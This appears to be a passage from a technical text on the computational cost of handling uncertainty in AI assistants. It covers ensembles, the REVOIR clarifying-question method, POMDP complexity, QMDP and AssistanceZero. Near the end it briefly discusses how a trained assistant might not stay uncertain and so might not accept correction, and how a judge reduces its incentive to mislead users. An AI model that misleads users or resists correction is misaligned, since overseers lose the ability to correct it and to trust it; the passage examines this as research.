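Using five models improves the estimate of the mean but leaves an error of about 71% in the estimate of the variance. For normally distributed scores, the error with K models shrinks only as √(2/(K − 1)), so reducing it to 20% takes 51 models. Storing 51 complete models would take 357 billion parameters, while 51 heads on a shared backbone would add only about 200,000 weights. A Bayesian last layer calculates the variance from a formula, so it has no sampling error.

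Designs with a shared backbone save computation by leaving out uncertainty about the features. Every head is affected by the backbone's errors, so the variance estimate can be precise but far too small. Sharing a backbone also rules out the varied pretraining that helped in the reward-ensemble experiments.

### What averaging costs a planner

A planner that averages over several models has to score each candidate plan under every model. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied planners that search a single learned world model. In one task, the planner scored 9,000 sequences of actions every time it planned. With five models, it would have to score each sequence five times, or 45,000 scorings in total.

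Much of that search was unnecessary, since the planner had the same success rate, 96%, when it scored only 2,400 sequences. Scoring each sequence with five models would then take 12,000 evaluations, a third more than the original planner used with one model. Li and colleagues didn't test ensembles, which might need more search, but their results suggest that a designer can offset much of the computation that averaging adds by cutting unnecessary search.

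Li and colleagues compared smaller search budgets with the full one on the same starting positions, and accepted a smaller budget once they were confident that any loss of performance was within a set tolerance. The accepted budgets ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the original. In one case the success rate fell from 95% to 89%, while in another it rose from 85% to 100% with a thirtieth of the search. The rise may have occurred because a longer search can exploit more of a model's errors, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

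### What several readings cost a language model

A language-model agent has to write out the possible readings of an instruction before it can average over them, and it pays for every token. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, measured this cost while testing a method called REVOIR. In their question-answering test, REVOIR did the following before each reply:

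1. It wrote five guesses about what the user meant and scored how well each fitted the conversation.
2. It proposed five clarifying questions and simulated the user's answer to each question under each guess, which makes 25 answers.
3. After each simulated answer, it updated its scores and estimated how good its reply would then be.
4. It asked the best question if the expected result, minus the cost to the user of reading and answering, was better than replying immediately.

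The test used ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film versions. The table shows results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The low and high settings differ in how many words REVOIR could let the user read and write without counting a penalty.

| Method | Tokens | Questions asked | Answer quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of an ordinary agent | 2,600 | 3.8 | 0.541 |
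| Five runs with a majority vote | 18,900 | 5.3 | 0.545 |
| Twenty runs with a majority vote | 73,900 | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, low setting | 10,600 | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, high setting | 21,500 | 5.6 | 0.553 |

At the low setting, REVOIR used four times as many tokens as the ordinary agent and gave answers of about the same quality, but it asked half as many questions, which saved the user time. Twenty runs took 28 times as much computation as one and raised quality by 0.023, but quality didn't rise steadily with the number of runs.

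REVOIR did better in a simulated kitchen, where an assistant cooks for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When its prompt included examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask good questions. It also asked roughly a fifth as many questions. So computation when making a decision can sometimes replace training. Language models played the users in both tests, so results could differ with real people.

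Giving a model more time to think won't necessarily make it spend that time on uncertainty. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of an ordinary agent based on GPT-5.4-mini above the low setting, it asked very few questions. They suggest it used the extra tokens to write a better answer to the question as it had understood it.

### Why planning to learn is so expensive

Suppose an assistant has four possible actions at each step, and the user can respond to each in three ways. Looking one step ahead means considering 4 × 3 = 12 outcomes. There are 144 outcomes after two steps, about 250,000 after five and 62 billion after ten.

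A planner that can observe the state avoids most of this work. Many histories lead to the same state, and the planner has to solve each state only once per step. With 1,000 states, four actions and ten steps, it evaluates 40,000 combinations of state, action and step. When part of the state is hidden, the best action depends on the planner's beliefs, and different histories usually lead to different beliefs, so few branches of the tree can be merged.

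Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that no method is likely to avoid this problem in general. The time needed to solve an ordinary MDP grows only as a power of its size, but the partially observed version with a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This makes it at least as hard as any problem that can be solved in unlimited time with memory that grows only as a power of the problem's size. They also showed that even unlimited computation in advance would probably not produce an optimal policy that runs quickly.

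The problem is still NP-complete when the planner gives up on learning and chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance, observing nothing along the way. It also remains hard when the planner is limited to small policies, according to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*. Even calculating the exact average reward of one such policy is hard in the worst case. But a planner can estimate the average with little computation by simulating the policy. With 10,000 independent runs, the standard error is at most 0.5% of the range of possible total rewards. Simulation makes it practical to compare a few policies, but not to search through all of them.

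Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that, with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always determine whether a POMDP has a policy that does better than a given target. Discounting later rewards doesn't change this, but it does allow an approximate solution, because the planner can ignore rewards far enough in the future. That may not help much in practice. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the planner has to look about 460 steps ahead to ignore no more than 1 point of the possible 100.

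These results concern the hardest cases. A particular problem can be much easier, especially if a few observations settle most of what matters.

### Looking only one step ahead

QMDP, a common approximation, assumes that the machine will know everything after its next action. Let b(θ) be the probability of goal θ, and let Q(a, θ) be the total reward from taking action a now and then acting optimally with θ known. QMDP chooses the action with the highest value of:

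Σ b(θ) · Q(a, θ)

The machine solves one ordinary MDP for each possible goal and then takes a weighted average, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of goals. Unlike a certainty-equivalent planner, it accounts for how badly its next action could turn out. But it won't give up any reward to learn the goal, because its calculation assumes it will learn the goal anyway.

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to one of two doors, with equal odds. The reward is 10 for delivering to the right door and −10 for the wrong one. Asking which door is right has a reward of −1. Waiting for a step has a reward of −0.5 and reveals nothing. The correct values are 0 for delivering at once and 10 − 1 = 9 for asking. QMDP assumes that the robot will know the right door after any action, so it values waiting at 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. The robot therefore keeps waiting, because its uncertainty and the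 calculation are the same at every step.

QMDP is exact in the action-separable games of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, such as the block-building game, because a single signal from the person resolves the robot's uncertainty. Once the values with a known goal are available, the running time of the paper's algorithm is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions the person has times the number the robot has. With 1,000 goals and 20 actions per player, that is 400,000 combinations. The algorithm checks whether the game meets the conditions, so a designer can tell when QMDP isn't safe to use.

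REVOIR looks slightly further ahead than QMDP. It simulates the answer to a question, so it can distinguish useful questions from useless waiting. But it assumes that the assistant will act right after the answer, so it can miss questions that are worth asking only together. Suppose a travel booking is worth 10 if both the city and the date are right and 0 otherwise, and the assistant has a 50% chance of guessing each correctly. Each question subtracts 3. Booking at once is worth 2.5, asking one question first is worth 5 − 3 = 2, and asking both is worth 10 − 6 = 4. REVOIR's rule compares only the first two options, so it would book at once.

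### AssistanceZero: moving the cost into training

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to plan under uncertainty in a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Earlier work on assistance games had used fewer than 20. The game is a simplified version of Minecraft in which a person and an assistant build a house from blocks on an 11-by-10-by-10 grid, but only the person can see the plan. Both players gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point for every mistake.

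AssistanceZero can't list 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so it predicts the type of block at each location separately. With ten types, including empty space, this takes 11,000 probabilities. Separate predictions lose information about how the blocks are related. If a wall is either all wood or all stone, the network can give each block a 50% chance of being wood, but those probabilities don't show that the blocks must match. This doesn't affect the mean reward, because the points for different blocks add up. But the relationship matters for learning, since one block placed by the person reveals the rest of the wall, so AssistanceZero predicts the whole house again after every move.

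The system extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. The network remembers what has happened in the game and has four outputs, or heads. They suggest the assistant's next action, estimate the total future reward, predict the house and predict the person's next action. To choose a move, the search repeats these steps:

1. It picks a promising action for the assistant, favoring actions it has tried less often.
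2. It draws a human action at random from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the new position and averages the reward over the predicted houses.
4. It continues until it reaches a new position, asks the network to evaluate that position and updates its estimates for the moves that led there.

Because the network makes a new prediction after each imagined human action, the search can account for what the assistant will learn by watching the human.

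During training, the system ran 500 rounds of 256 parallel games, with 64 steps per game in each round, for a total of about 8.2 million moves. With 100 simulations per move, training needed about 820 million network evaluations, not counting weight updates.

After training, the assistant no longer needed the search. In a test with a simulated person who imitated human players, the person placed or broke 200 blocks when building alone and 158 with the assistant. The number was still 158 when the search was turned off and the assistant used only the network's suggested actions, and the assistant built about 27% of the house with or without the search. The network had learned to choose the moves that the search would have found, so most of the computation for planning had moved into training.

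PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that doesn't use search, did much worse. Even its best version, which had a modified reward and an extra training signal, only reduced the number of actions the person took to 191. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that most blocks placed early in training are wrong, so PPO learns to build almost nothing before it can learn to predict the house. A version of AssistanceZero without memory was also nearly useless, since it couldn't accumulate evidence about the goal.

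### Choosing the simulated person

The assistant also needs a model of how people build. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models, using 18 recorded games by five people. Two were based on the assumption that people try to maximize reward, three imitated the recordings, and three combined imitation with tree search. The table shows four of the eight. A lower prediction error means the model gave higher probabilities to the actions people took when building alone.

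| Human model | Prediction error | Share of house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximizer trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward maximizers were too fast and predicted people's actions badly. Imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors added up over a long game, and it built only half as much as real people. Adding search to imitation corrected the speed with little loss of accuracy. Assistants trained with these combined models also worked best with the other simulated people, so Laidlaw and colleagues used one of the combined models for their main comparison.

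In that comparison, the simulated person needed 245 actions alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about 26% of the house. With a network trained by supervised fine-tuning to copy a human expert assistant, the person still needed 241.

AssistanceZero also helped real people. Sixteen participants each built the same house once for practice and then under four conditions in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. When AssistanceZero built a wall too high and the participant broke one of the extra blocks, it could work out the right height and remove the rest.

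The experiments don't show how much of the benefit came from averaging. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't run a full RLHF baseline, because people would have had to compare single actions, such as moving left or up, which are hard to judge in isolation. The fine-tuned assistant learned from only nine games with a human expert, although it was first trained to predict human moves in 10,000 simulated games. A more direct test would keep AssistanceZero's search but have it plan for only the most likely house.

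### A guarantee for simpler games

AssistanceZero comes with no guarantee that its policy is close to optimal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves such a guarantee for a simpler kind of game. In each round, the person has a preference that the assistant can't see. The person acts, the assistant sees that action and responds, and both receive the same reward.

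Even this game has too many strategies to check one by one. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ ways for the person to signal and 5⁵ ways for the assistant to respond, or about 30 billion pairs. Each human action paired with a response is like an item on a menu, and the person picks whichever item best suits the current preference. A new item adds less to a long menu than to a short one, because the person probably already has something nearly as good. Fast algorithms for problems with this property, called submodularity, are guaranteed to find a fairly good solution.

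In the long run, the paper's algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most researchers believe is false. The shortfall from the 63% target, averaged over T rounds, shrinks roughly as 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree on a code in advance, the shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many.

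The guarantee's conditions are far from everyday use. The person has to follow a learning algorithm too, and the assistant has to see the reward after every round. Actions also can't have lasting effects, so the guarantee doesn't cover building a house over 1,500 steps or an agent deleting a file.

### Explicit and learned uncertainty

When AssistanceZero uses its search, a designer can inspect the predicted house and knows that the program averages over that prediction. Without the search, the network suggests actions directly. It learned to imitate the search on the training houses, but its suggestions may not account for the possible goals in an unfamiliar situation.

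For the same reason, the safety argument for assistance games may not carry over to large language models. Training selects a network that scores well on the training examples, and the network then does the reasoning. Among the many networks that could score equally well, some might keep track of what the user could want and revise their beliefs, while others might rely on habits that happened to work in training. Developers can reward the right behavior on the examples they have, but they don't know how to specify the reasoning behind it.

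Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in an assistance game in which a simulated user has a hidden task and a second model judges the final result. This would reward useful questions and give the assistant less reason to mislead the user, because the judge knows the task. It could produce a more helpful assistant even if nobody can confirm that the assistant represents its uncertainty. But the argument that a machine will accept correction depends on the machine remaining uncertain in situations that training didn't cover.

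REVOIR records its guesses and their scores as text that a developer can read. However, a language model produces the scores, so they may be wrong, and the user pays for the extra tokens on every decision. These drawbacks are a reason to use explicit averaging selectively.

### Where to spend computation first

An agent can start by scoring each plausible action under each plausible reading, which takes little computation. With five readings and four actions, it needs 20 scores. From these it can find the action with the best average, and an upper bound on how much any question, test or longer plan could improve on that average.

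In the example of the old project folder, archiving is worth 7.9 on average. If it were clear what the owner wanted, the program could get 10 in either case, so planning to learn can add at most 2.1. If every way of finding out would reduce the value by more than that, the program can archive the folder without further planning. This limit is reliable only if the list of readings includes the right one.

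As with questions to the user, the agent should prioritize further computation for decisions that have high stakes, are hard to reverse, and depend on something it can find out. If nobody knows the answer and no test would reveal it, the agent gains nothing by planning to learn, although averaging can still lead it to choose a safer action.

In the question-answering test, using 20 runs instead of one added about 71,000 tokens, or 14 cents at $2 per million tokens. Checking 1,000 actions this way would add about $143. Checking only the irreversible ones, about 8 in 1,000 in Anthropic's sample, would add $1.14.
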